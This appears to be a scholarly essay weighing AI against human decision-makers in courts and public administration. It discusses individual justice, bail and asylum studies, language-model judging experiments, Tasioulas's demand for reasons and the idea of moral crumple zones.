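Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, and thinks that giving a model more features would never be enough. According to the 2019 paper, a model gives the same output to any two people with the same features. Adding features therefore sorts people into smaller groups but, as Binns points out, still treats each person as a member of a group.

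A member of the public who took part in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) called a woman the victim of a system that "has to generalise based on, like, somebody else". Geddes (2022) similarly argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms used in courts get their authority from patterns in populations, whereas the law has traditionally relied on carefully evaluating the individual.

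But people generalise as well. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who asked in 1952 how a doctor could base treatment on past patients if every patient were unique. A housing officer likewise knows how epilepsy affects people because other people have had it. Taken literally, individual justice would rule out human officials along with machines. A weaker version, which is easier to defend, lets the officer generalise but requires them to be open to any relevant reason the applicant gives, including one that nobody anticipated. A model with fixed inputs cannot meet even this weaker requirement, because it has no input for an unanticipated reason.

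Binns also identifies two difficulties with relying on people for individual justice. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and an officer who treats every case as unique may give similar applicants different decisions. Organisations may also distribute it unequally, giving some people a human hearing and others only a system's output.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, drew a related distinction in 1976 between deciding and choosing. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of his book from the US Social Science Research Council, deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program, while choosing is the product of judgement and can take in things that aren't mathematical, such as emotions. In these terms, applying a savings limit is deciding, and accepting late medical evidence from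 a man who was in hospital is choosing. Weizenbaum accepted that AI might be possible but argued that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

Weizenbaum's distinction is hard to test as it stands. If choosing is by definition something other than calculation, nothing a computer does can count as choosing, however good the result. A more useful question is what people do when they interpret, weigh and make exceptions, and whether a machine can do the same.

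### Language models that argue about exceptions

In 1976 no program could read a file of letters and produce an argument about what should happen to the person they concerned. Language models can, which undermines the objection about fixed inputs, because an applicant can give a reason in ordinary words. These models may also avoid the target problem in Huq's example, since a council could give a model the *Hotak* test without training it on officers' past decisions.

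Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had been severely injured in a car accident. She could recover $750,000 for pain and similar losses under Nebraska law, but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such damages. The judge had to decide which law applied. In some versions the court followed Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it followed South Dakota's standard, which applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The original researchers took that to be the state where both parties lived.

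GPT-5 gave the answer counted as correct in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard, and explained it clearly. The judges gave that answer 52 per cent of the time. A language model can therefore apply a standard to a case, at least where earlier rulings point fairly clearly to one answer.

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges were simply wrong, because the South Dakota standard allows other answers. The judges also chose the law without a cap in 69 per cent of cases, although it was the expected answer in only 54 per cent. They may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, though the sample is too small to be sure. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found a similar contrast in a war crimes appeal. GPT-4o followed precedent however sympathetic the defendant seemed, much as law students had, whereas sympathy had influenced 31 federal judges. Whether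 the model was the better judge depends on whether judges should sometimes depart from a rule.

Language models have also been stricter than people about exceptions. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) put six dilemmas to 303 people and 13 models in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. When a family's income was one dollar over the limit for welfare benefits, 79 per cent of people approved the benefits, while the models mostly refused. Telling models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. Training OpenAI models on just 50 human explanations brought their answers much closer to people's, even in unrelated dilemmas.

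These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a little training made them less rigid, so their rigidity is probably not inherent in the technology. The participants weren't officials, and a real official who paid the family might be breaking the law. Judgement also includes knowing when one has the power to make an exception.

Interpretation is harder to test, because a disputed word may have no agreed meaning to check an answer against. The American judge Kevin Newsom has used ChatGPT to explore the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's answer can contain a value judgement but look like a statement of fact, and can leave out the rival readings the parties are arguing over. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' readings of legal language poorly matched people's, but it tested older models such as GPT-4.

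One could conclude that the distinction no longer holds, because a system that finds facts, interprets, weighs and argues for exceptions attempts every part of the decision. On this view, we reserve the word "judgement" for people only out of habit. Defenders of the distinction can answer that someone still made the choice, only earlier. If 50 explanations determine how strict a model is about the extra dollar, whoever selected them chose for every family before hearing from any of them. This answer is persuasive for exceptions, which are meant to respond to something about a particular family. It is weaker for interpretation, because most people would want "vulnerable" to mean the same thing for everyone.

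### Officials who behave like formulas

The comparison also depends on what officials do with a heavy caseload. Harris County holds tens of thousands of bail hearings a year. After setting aside the rulings that no decision tree explained, Manchanda and colleagues found that a tree with at most five questions in a row could reproduce at least 85 per cent of the remaining rulings for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Excluding those rulings makes the trees seem more accurate than they are. If a magistrate had the typical 18 per cent removed, 85 per cent of the rest is only about 70 per cent of all their rulings. Even so, five questions about matters such as age and previous warrants account for a large share of the rulings.

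The magistrates also differed from one another. The same magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. A critic of the norm can fairly say that these defendants already face a formula, which varies with the magistrate on duty, and that a published formula would at least be the same for everybody.

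Supporters of the norm can reply that an official may consider a case and still rule predictably, because most cases are probably ordinary. Judgement would show mainly in the unusual ones, and the magistrate who heard that a defendant had been in custody elsewhere responded to that fact. The magistrate could do so because magistrates hear from a prosecutor and a public defender before they rule. Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in batches, could not have learned of anything similar. The reply therefore applies only to offices that give officials time to consider a case and a way to hear from the person it concerns.

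## The argument for letting AI decide

Officials who have time to consider a case and hear from the person still get some cases wrong. The argument for letting AI decide starts from those mistakes and has three premises:

1. AI makes fewer mistakes than officials and treats similar cases alike more often.
2. Being decided about correctly matters more to the person concerned than anything else about the decision.
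3. Adding a human to the process does not reduce the number of mistakes.

If all three premises hold for some type of decision, requiring a human to make that decision harms the people the requirement is meant to protect. Someone who accepts the first two but rejects the third should want officials and AI to work together, since the combination would then make the fewest mistakes. The third premise depends on how well reviewers catch a machine's errors. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from comparing officials with machines that work alone.

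### Formulas against experts

Researchers compared experts with formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl, the psychologist behind the broken-leg example, reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts' predictions with a statistical formula's. In one of them, by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors interviewed new university students and predicted their grades. A formula that used only the student's rank at school and an aptitude test score did at least as well. Meehl found much the same in nearly every study. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of his work, describes his conclusion as strongly favouring the statistical methods.

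In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing formulas with experts. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was little difference in the other 65. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

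A likely reason is that a formula gives each fact the same weight every time. An expert's weights vary with tiredness, mood and the last case they saw, which adds mistakes even if the weights are right on average.

Formulas and experts performed about equally well in many of the studies, so the results mainly show that a formula is seldom worse than an expert. That is enough to support letting AI decide if the formula is also quicker and cheaper. But predicting a patient's relapse, as a therapist does, is different from applying a legal standard, so the results apply best to decisions that are mostly predictions.

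### Who would have come back to court

Bail is one such decision. Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial by predicting whether they will return to court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the city's arrests from 2008 to 2013, using each defendant's age, criminal record and current charge.

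The main difficulty was that nobody knew whether jailed defendants would have missed a court date if released, because the records covered only what released defendants did. Judges may have jailed some people for good reasons that were not in their files, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Those defendants would then have been riskier than released ones with identical files, and a model that learned only from released defendants would have underestimated their risk.

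The researchers worked around this by using the differences between judges. Cases reached judges more or less by chance, and some judges released more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. From the lenient judge's 90, the model picks the 10 it rates most likely to miss court as the ones to jail. The lenient judge released the other 80, so the records show how many of them came back. If more came back than among the strict judge's 80, the model chose whom else to jail better than the strict judge did. In the New York data, the model chose better than the strict judges.

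The study's best-known figures depend on the further assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. On that assumption, following the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed dates. The first method is more convincing because it relies only on observed outcomes, but it measures a smaller change.

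Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that judges responded to "noise" as if it were a signal, meaning that they were influenced by details with no bearing on whether a defendant would return to court. The team found similar results in national data.

The New York figures describe simulated decisions about people arrested more than a decade ago, under bail laws that the state has since changed. In later work on the city's judges, Ashesh Rambachan more cautiously estimates that at least 20 per cent make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That estimate is a minimum, so it does not show whether most judges use the information in front of them well.

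### Which judge hears the case

Mistakes are much harder to count in asylum cases, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a person who was allowed to stay, but researchers can still study how much judges differ. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. In the Miami court, Colombians had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. Asylum officers, who decide some claims before they reach a court, also differed. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68 per cent.

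In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, the statisticians Auerbach and Sobel (2026) dispute the idea that asylum is a lottery. They point out that a judge's grant rate depends on which cases the judge receives, and that two judges at the same court may not have served at the same time. Grant rates also reveal little about whether judges agree, since two judges who each grant half their cases might agree about every applicant or about none.

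Auerbach and Sobel studied applications filed in 16 courts between 2007 and 2014, comparing each judge with a colleague who was hearing cases on the same day. They used the colleague's decisions about similar applicants to estimate how the colleague would have ruled. The database does not record how strong each applicant's evidence was, so they had to assume how similarly the two judges would have reacted to it. Depending on that assumption, average agreement lies between 63 and 88 per cent. Their preferred figure is 78 per cent, roughly how often two randomly chosen judges would agree if seven in eight would rule the same way.

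Even 78 per cent agreement means that more than one applicant in five would have had a different result with another judge. The figure may also make the courts look more consistent than they are. Only about 30 per cent of the applications ended in a grant and 10 per cent in a denial. In the rest, the applicant withdrew or abandoned the claim, or the case ended in some other way. Auerbach and Sobel count these cases as "not granted" too, so the figure can include agreement on applications that neither judge would have had to decide.

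Judges who grant very few applications will also agree often. The Los Angeles judges granted about 9 per cent. Two judges who each granted 9 per cent entirely at random would agree 84 per cent of the time, nearly always by refusing the same person. The same caution applies to AI, since a program that refused everybody would be perfectly consistent. But a fixed program does remove chance, because it gives the same file the same answer in any court on any day.

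### Language models as judges

A language model doesn't automatically have that advantage, because it can answer the same question differently each time. In January 2025 Posner and Saran released the first version of their test on the war crimes appeal. The defendant was a general who had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the deciding question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. In an earlier experiment, 31 federal judges had each received one of two precedents, which gave opposite answers. They had also read about either a remorseful general who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the court. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four combinations 25 times.

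When the precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld the conviction every time for the unrepentant general but only 40 per cent of the time for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs for the unrepentant general and in all 25 for the remorseful one. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did.

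The comparison has several weaknesses. Only about eight judges saw each version, and they had at most an hour. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the two longest documents because the full texts were too long for it to process at once. A judge might also reasonably think that remorse is some evidence of what the general had intended.

The car accident test, in which GPT-5 made no mistakes, used more judges and gave the models the full documents. Posner and Saran also ran it on seven other models. The table counts a ruling as correct if it matched the answer the designers of the original experiment expected.

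| Decision-maker | Correct rulings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The best models from 2025 were perfect on this task, and companies have released stronger ones since. But GPT-4.1 did far worse than GPT-4o, which came out almost a year earlier, so a court that switched to the newer model would have got worse results.

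*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three AI models with laypeople and legal professionals across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The models' answers varied far less than people's did. However, unlike people, who balance law against justice, the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

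Harder cases are a tougher test of consistency. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes an experiment by Suttle and David Lillis on appeals that had divided real judges in Ireland, the United States, and England and Wales. Four language models of differing quality wrote arguments for each side, and other models judged the cases 24,000 times. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so no advocate could keep winning just because it had the better side. The stronger advocate still typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63 and more than 90 per cent of the time, depending on which model judged.

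A litigant with a better lawyer would therefore have an advantage before these models. Suttle notes that nobody knows whether human judges are harder to sway. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the quality of legal representation strongly affected an applicant's chance of winning asylum. The models' consistency looks excellent where the law is fairly settled, but much less impressive where good lawyers could argue either side.

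### Delay and cost

Officials are also slow. Auerbach and Sobel report that the average wait for a US asylum hearing now exceeds four years because applications rose sharply after 2014. Many cases remain open after six years. During that time, a person with a good claim doesn't know whether they can stay, and witnesses move away or forget.

Comparisons of accuracy usually leave out delay. Suppose a court reaches the right answer for 95 per cent of people entitled to asylum but takes four years, while an AI system reaches it for 90 per cent in a week. For every 100 such people, the AI system wrongly refuses 10 instead of 5, but it protects the other 90 within a week instead of making them wait four years. If the 10 can appeal to a court whose queue has become much shorter, they may well get the right answer sooner than they would have under the old system. If the government deports them before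 they can appeal, the AI system has put 5 more people in danger than the court would have.

Delay is therefore a better argument for automating approvals than for automating refusals. DWP already uses a similar system for advances, which pays most people at once and leaves refusals to staff. The time saved depends on how many people qualify. In the data Auerbach and Sobel used, New York's immigration judges granted 56 per cent of applications, so automatic approval might remove half of that court's queue. In Los Angeles it would remove less than a tenth.

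The cost of human decisions varies just as widely. Big Brother Watch estimates that there are almost a million requests for advances a year. If a DWP employee spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take about 250,000 hours a year, or roughly 150 full-time staff, which a department of DWP's size could probably afford. An asylum hearing, by contrast, can occupy a judge, an interpreter and lawyers for hours. So automation saves the most on long hearings, where people tend to have the most to lose.

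Cost matters most to people who would otherwise get no decision at all. The American Arbitration Association, a private dispute-resolution body, has launched an AI arbitration service. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture by Posner, describes such services as promising faster and much cheaper rulings. Someone owed $900 might reasonably accept a slightly less reliable arbitrator if a human one would cost more than the debt. A less reliable decision is harder to justify for someone who has no choice about who decides.

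### Correct for whom

The second premise seems plausible for people who are in the right. If an official gets 10 per cent of benefit claims wrong and a system gets 5 per cent wrong, most people entitled to the benefit would choose the system, however kind the official was, because they need the money for rent. Some also care about who decides and how, but few would accept a much higher risk of losing their income for that reason.

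However, the overall error rate may be the wrong number to compare. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 are entitled to a benefit.

| | Official | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled applicants wrongly refused | 45 | 63 |
| Other applicants wrongly paid | 55 | 7 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 70 |

The system makes 30 fewer mistakes than the official, but an entitled applicant should still prefer the official, who wrongly refuses 5 per cent of entitled people while the system wrongly refuses 7 per cent. Supporters of AI can reply that the office could adjust the system's threshold until it wrongly refused only 45 people. If the system is good enough, it will still wrongly approve fewer people than the official. That is a fair reply, but it requires someone to count wrongful refusals separately and care about them. An office under pressure to reduce overpayments has a reason to leave the threshold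 where it is.

Both premises also need a correct answer to measure against. New York provided one, because defendants either came back or didn't, although that left out other things a judge might care about. In the accident case, the experimenters picked the answer, and some judges who disagreed may have had good legal grounds. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the paper behind Suttle's article, accepts that hard legal questions have no ground truth to test answers against.

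A well-written explanation doesn't solve this problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people rated how models reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 rated answers, the thoroughness of the reasoning had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model predicted the court's ruling. An official would have had little basis for trusting a model because its reasons were thorough.

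Supporters can point out that officials also work without a ground truth. This removes one reason for preferring officials, but it gives no reason for preferring AI. The claim that AI makes fewer mistakes is well supported for decisions about events that someone can later observe, such as a missed court date, but it has little support where the parties disagree about what the standard means.

### Ten employers and one model

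Consistency can do harm when many organisations use the same system. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers. In the first case, each employer's own hiring manager wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, independently of the other managers. In the second, all ten employers use one model that wrongly rejects 5 per cent.

| | Ten independent managers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
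| Wrongful rejections, out of 10,000 decisions | 1,000 | 500 |
| Qualified people rejected by all ten employers | almost certainly 0 | 50 |

If ten managers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting a qualified person, the chance that all ten reject the same person is one in ten billion. About 93 per cent of qualified people are rejected at most twice, and almost everyone is accepted by at least one employer. The model makes half as many mistakes, but they all affect the same 50 people, who are rejected by all ten employers.

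Real managers aren't independent, though. Perhaps 40 of the 1,000 applicants have something that every manager dislikes, such as a long gap in employment. If the managers wrongly reject about 6 per cent of the others independently, their average error rate is still 10 per cent, but now every manager rejects the same 40 people, which is almost as bad as the shared model. Having many human decision-makers therefore protects people less the more those decision-makers share the same prejudices.

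Buying models from different companies might not bring back much variety. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how models answer legal questions, found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the models came from different families. Such uniformity is welcome only when the models are right. In the accident case, GPT-4.1 applied South Dakota's standard correctly every time and Wyoming's rule incorrectly every time, so a Wyoming court that relied on it would have got the choice of law wrong for every such litigant.

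Defenders of a shared model can say its mistakes are easier to fix, since one correction helps everybody, whereas an employer can't quickly retrain hundreds of managers. This is an advantage if someone finds the mistake, but employers often won't, because they never see how the people they rejected would have performed, just as New York's records could not show whether jailed defendants would have come back. To find out, an employer would have to hire some people the model rejected and see how they perform.

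The objection is weaker where only one authority can decide. A claimant can't take her request for an advance to nine other departments, so she gains little from varied decision-makers unless she applies again and gets a different official. A lower rate of wrongful refusals probably matters more to her than who makes the mistakes.

### What a hearing adds

A consistent system can also miss a fact that would have come out at a hearing, as when the defendant in Harris County explained that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Yet in the older studies that Grove and colleagues combined, formulas beat experts by more when the experts had interviewed the person, possibly because the experts relied too much on strong impressions from the interviews. New York's judges also saw defendants in person, but the model made better predictions from the file.

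But in the few studies where experts did better than the formula, they usually had information it lacked. Both findings would make sense if people are good at gathering facts and less good at combining them. An official could then hold the hearing and record the facts, and the system could weigh them.

A language model could work from a transcript of the hearing, but it might respond to how well the applicant or their lawyer argued, as the models in Suttle's experiment did. Giving everyone a proper hearing would also remove much of the promised saving in time and money, because the hearing is usually the slow and expensive part.

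## The argument that people are owed a human decision

Many lawyers and philosophers think a person whose rights are at stake is owed a decision-maker who can hear them, give the reasons that led to the decision and answer for the result. They argue that only a human can do all of this, so a human must decide. On this view, a hearing does more than collect facts. Someone who sees it only as a way to collect facts will want to replace it with anything cheaper that collects them equally well.

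The argument does not assume that people are more accurate than machines. If it is sound, having a machine decide a claim could wrong the claimant even when the claim is correctly refused. Better predictions, like those of the New York bail model, might outweigh that wrong but would not remove it.

### What the losing side is owed

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) asks whether replacing judges with AI would strengthen the rule of law. He deliberately defines the rule of law narrowly, as a set of formal requirements, such as that rules be clear, public and stable. Another requirement is congruence, which means that officials must decide cases by the rules the state has announced. This requirement should favour AI, which doesn't get tired or take bribes, but Tasioulas argues that congruence also concerns how officials reach their decisions.

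His reason is that these requirements exist to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them. A claimant reads the rules and plans her life around them. When an official applies those rules and explains how, the claimant can check the reasoning, see that someone considered her arguments, and challenge a mistake. If the official tossed a coin and happened to reach the lawful result, the claimant would get what the law required, but not because the official had applied it.

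For an AI system, Tasioulas divides the demand for reasons into four parts:

1. An explanation must exist and be available. SCHUFA failed here when it treated its calculations as a trade secret.
2. An ordinary person must be able to understand it.
3. It must justify the decision as well as describe its cause. Researchers found that one image classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture, which explains its answers without justifying them.
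4. The justification must have produced the decision. Reasons that a system composes afterwards, for a result it reached in some other way, do not count.

A human judge also commits to following the law and to a particular ruling in each case, and the losing party can hold the judge accountable for both. Tasioulas thinks people value this accountability even when they strongly disagree with the ruling, which would help explain why some want a court hearing even when they expect to lose. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose the algorithm herself but reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even knowing that a human might make more errors.

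Supporters of AI can reply that a human always answers for the system, because people designed it and chose to use it. Tasioulas accepts this but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility, owed loosely to everyone the system affects. For example, the officials who set the threshold in DWP's advances model could explain their choice to claimants in general, but none of them made a decision about the cleaner.

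### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the American legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a defence of human judgement that would survive any improvement in the technology. They expect the usual defence, that people catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin as technology evolves". They instead propose role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy the people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. Since a machine cannot stand trial, they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

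Role-reversibility fits juries well but many other human decision-makers badly. A US citizen who serves as an immigration judge cannot face deportation, and a housing officer with a secure salary is unlikely to become homeless. If role-reversibility requires that decision-makers could actually face the kind of decision they make, these officials already do not meet the requirement. If they only need to imagine being in the applicant's position, the argument depends on sympathy, and their own liability is irrelevant.

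In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects that a system of AI judges might achieve the purposes of role-reversibility by other means. For example, if one purpose is to discourage careless harshness, low maximum sentences and regular audits might achieve it even though an AI judge could never be sentenced itself.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later connected the principle to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They think mercy cannot be automated, even in theory. Tasioulas's work suggests a limit to this claim. He points out that the law itself can provide for mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency. A machine could apply a guideline like that, but it would be much stranger to say that it had shown mercy where no rule called for any.

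### Whether only a human can do it

Paar (2026) defends the full claim that only humans can judge. Paar argues that AI lacks the social skills to establish facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a result, and that these are differences of kind that better technology won't remove. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more cautiously that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and might never be.

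The claim about legal skill is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident case. Language models also weaken much of Tasioulas's complaint about explanations, which he directs mainly at systems that find statistical patterns in data. A language model can answer a claimant in plain language and cite the considerations the law treats as relevant, which meets the first three parts of his demand reasonably well. The fourth is still a problem, because a model can write convincing reasons that played no part in its answer.

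Human judges have the same problem, though. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that had influenced them. One way to detect such an influence is to change a fact that should not matter and see whether the ruling changes. Researchers can run this test on a model hundreds of times with the same file, whereas a judge who has decided a case can't decide it again as if for the first time. It may therefore be easier to verify that the stated reasons really produced the decision when a machine made it than when a person did.

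Answerability is a better ground for the premise. An official who wrongly refuses a claim can be questioned about it, apologise, feel ashamed and lose their job. A developer can correct a model, but only as one corrects a faulty instrument. Tasioulas argues that AI "as we currently know it" cannot make commitments, because it cannot step back and consider whether to be bound by the law at all. Some may doubt this, given how AI agents now reason about their own aims, but no court or department has a way to hold a model to account for a decision, so the people around the model have to answer for it instead.

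Tasioulas also considers the complaint that he compares real machines with ideal judges, when many actual judges give poor reasons and rarely answer for anything. He replies that human judges could at least do better, which gives people something to hope for. That is fairly persuasive for courts that hold public hearings and publish their reasons, but it would mean very little to Cigna's patients.

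### A day in robot court

If a human decision has this special value, we might expect ordinary people to notice when it is missing. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with two experiments on American adults. Each participant read a story about a man called John Smith, who lost in every version. He failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, stayed in jail before his trial, or received the longest possible sentence for manslaughter.

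The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. They varied whether the decision was understandable, meaning that anyone could follow it on a flowchart and see how much each factor mattered. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

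| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Stories | Refund, bail, sentencing | Bail |
| Effect of an algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Effect of a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Effect of an understandable decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Participants rated the algorithm about half a point less fair than a human. This gap did not differ significantly between the three stories, even though one concerned only a smudge on a lens. The story mattered more. When a human decided, participants rated the sentencing procedure about 1.4 points fairer than the refund procedure, a difference roughly three times as large as the gap between human and algorithm.

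Participants also rated the algorithm higher when it offered a hearing, so they did not regard talking to a machine as pointless. In the second study, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised ratings by about as much as using an algorithm lowered them, so an AI judge that offered both would score about the same as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The result is useful to anyone replacing a poor human procedure, but a human judge who offered both would still score higher than the AI.

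In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that beliefs about how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether anyone understood his perspective. This is awkward for the argument that people are owed a human decision. If participants disliked the algorithm mostly because they thought it made more mistakes, evidence that it made fewer might change their minds.

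Reasons seem to matter even more than hearings. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 Germans with decision letters about moving a refugee to another reception centre, allocating daycare places and admitting a student to university. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. Some gave no reasons, some mentioned only "applicable regulations" or a general rule, and some gave reasons specific to the case, such as that the daycare centres a mother had chosen had no free places.

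Without an individual explanation, automated decisions scored roughly half a point or more below human ones on a 7-point scale. With an individual explanation, the gap fell to about 0.2 points. The researchers estimated that an automated letter explaining what had decided the case scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter that explained nothing. An authority that wants people to accept its refusals might therefore achieve more by explaining them properly than by having an official sign them.

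Recent experiments have tested the arrangement that most offices promise, in which a person reviews an algorithm's recommendation. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found that human review removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human barely looked at the case. It closed the gap fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people saw AI judges as less fair but viewed a human working with AI much as they viewed a human alone.

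The larger study warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. Its result also limits what any of these experiments can prove about what people are owed. If a brief glance by a judge satisfies most participants, many of them would presumably have accepted Cigna's procedure too, at least until they learned what the doctors were doing. Public opinion is good evidence about whether people will put up with a procedure but poor evidence about whether it respects them, especially when the respondents have read a short story about somebody else.

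### Judging the opinion or the instrument

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) thinks this attention to process is a mistake. He proposes a competition in which software and human judges write opinions. If the software regularly wins and is secure against hacking, he thinks we should accept it as a judge, even though no human judgement produced its opinions. Tasioulas quotes his view that an oath and a sense of responsibility are valuable only as "means to an end", which is fair, sound and efficient results.

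This is a serious challenge, because a litigant can't see what a human judge is thinking either. She receives a result and an opinion. If a machine can produce better ones sooner, insisting on a human judge gives her a worse ruling for the sake of something she can't observe.

Persuasion is a weak measure because a competition could reward a program for being able to make either result look right. In Suttle's experiment, the stronger AI advocate usually won whichever side it was on. A better test would alter the facts and the precedents, and check that the rulings changed only when the law required it. Tasioulas also worries that people would, over time, lose the skill of judging if they no longer decided real cases. Experts would then get worse at assessing the software's opinions.

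According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Aziz Huq's article "A Right to a Human Decision" examines the possible justifications for such a right and finds all of them inadequate. Huq would replace it with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that the predicted outcome occurs for about 30 of every 100 people it rates at 30 per cent. Huq's standard also covers due process, privacy and discrimination.

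One attraction of this right is that people could enforce it. A group of claimants could take an authority to court if it had no figures showing that its tool is calibrated. A right to a human decision, by contrast, is satisfied even if the official is prejudiced or tired. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Huq finds no intrinsic moral objection to automated government, though he accepts technical and practical limits on it.

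Huq's proposal still differs from what Tasioulas demands. In an essay for the magazine Psyche, Huq describes his right as less a claim to a correct decision than a claim to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument. Calibration measures how a tool performs across many people, so the man with epilepsy could have a perfectly calibrated score of 0.3 and still not know why the council thinks he in particular isn't vulnerable. Huq's proposal suits bail much better than decisions about legal vulnerability, because people can check a tool's calibration on missed court dates but can't check it on vulnerability in the same way. A defendant could also reasonably want a right to both a calibrated score and a person who has to explain what they did with it.

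### Blame without control

Asking for a human to answer for the result can also harm that person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which blame fell on a person with only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects the system by absorbing the blame. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* gives examples, including the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

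A benefits office could easily do the same to its staff. Suppose a reviewer declines an advance and the claimant's children go hungry. The reviewer's name is on the file, but the reviewer had four minutes to decide, had no influence over the threshold and did not know why the case had arrived. If the office disciplined the reviewer, the claimant would have someone to blame, but the people who allowed only four minutes per case would not have to explain their decision.

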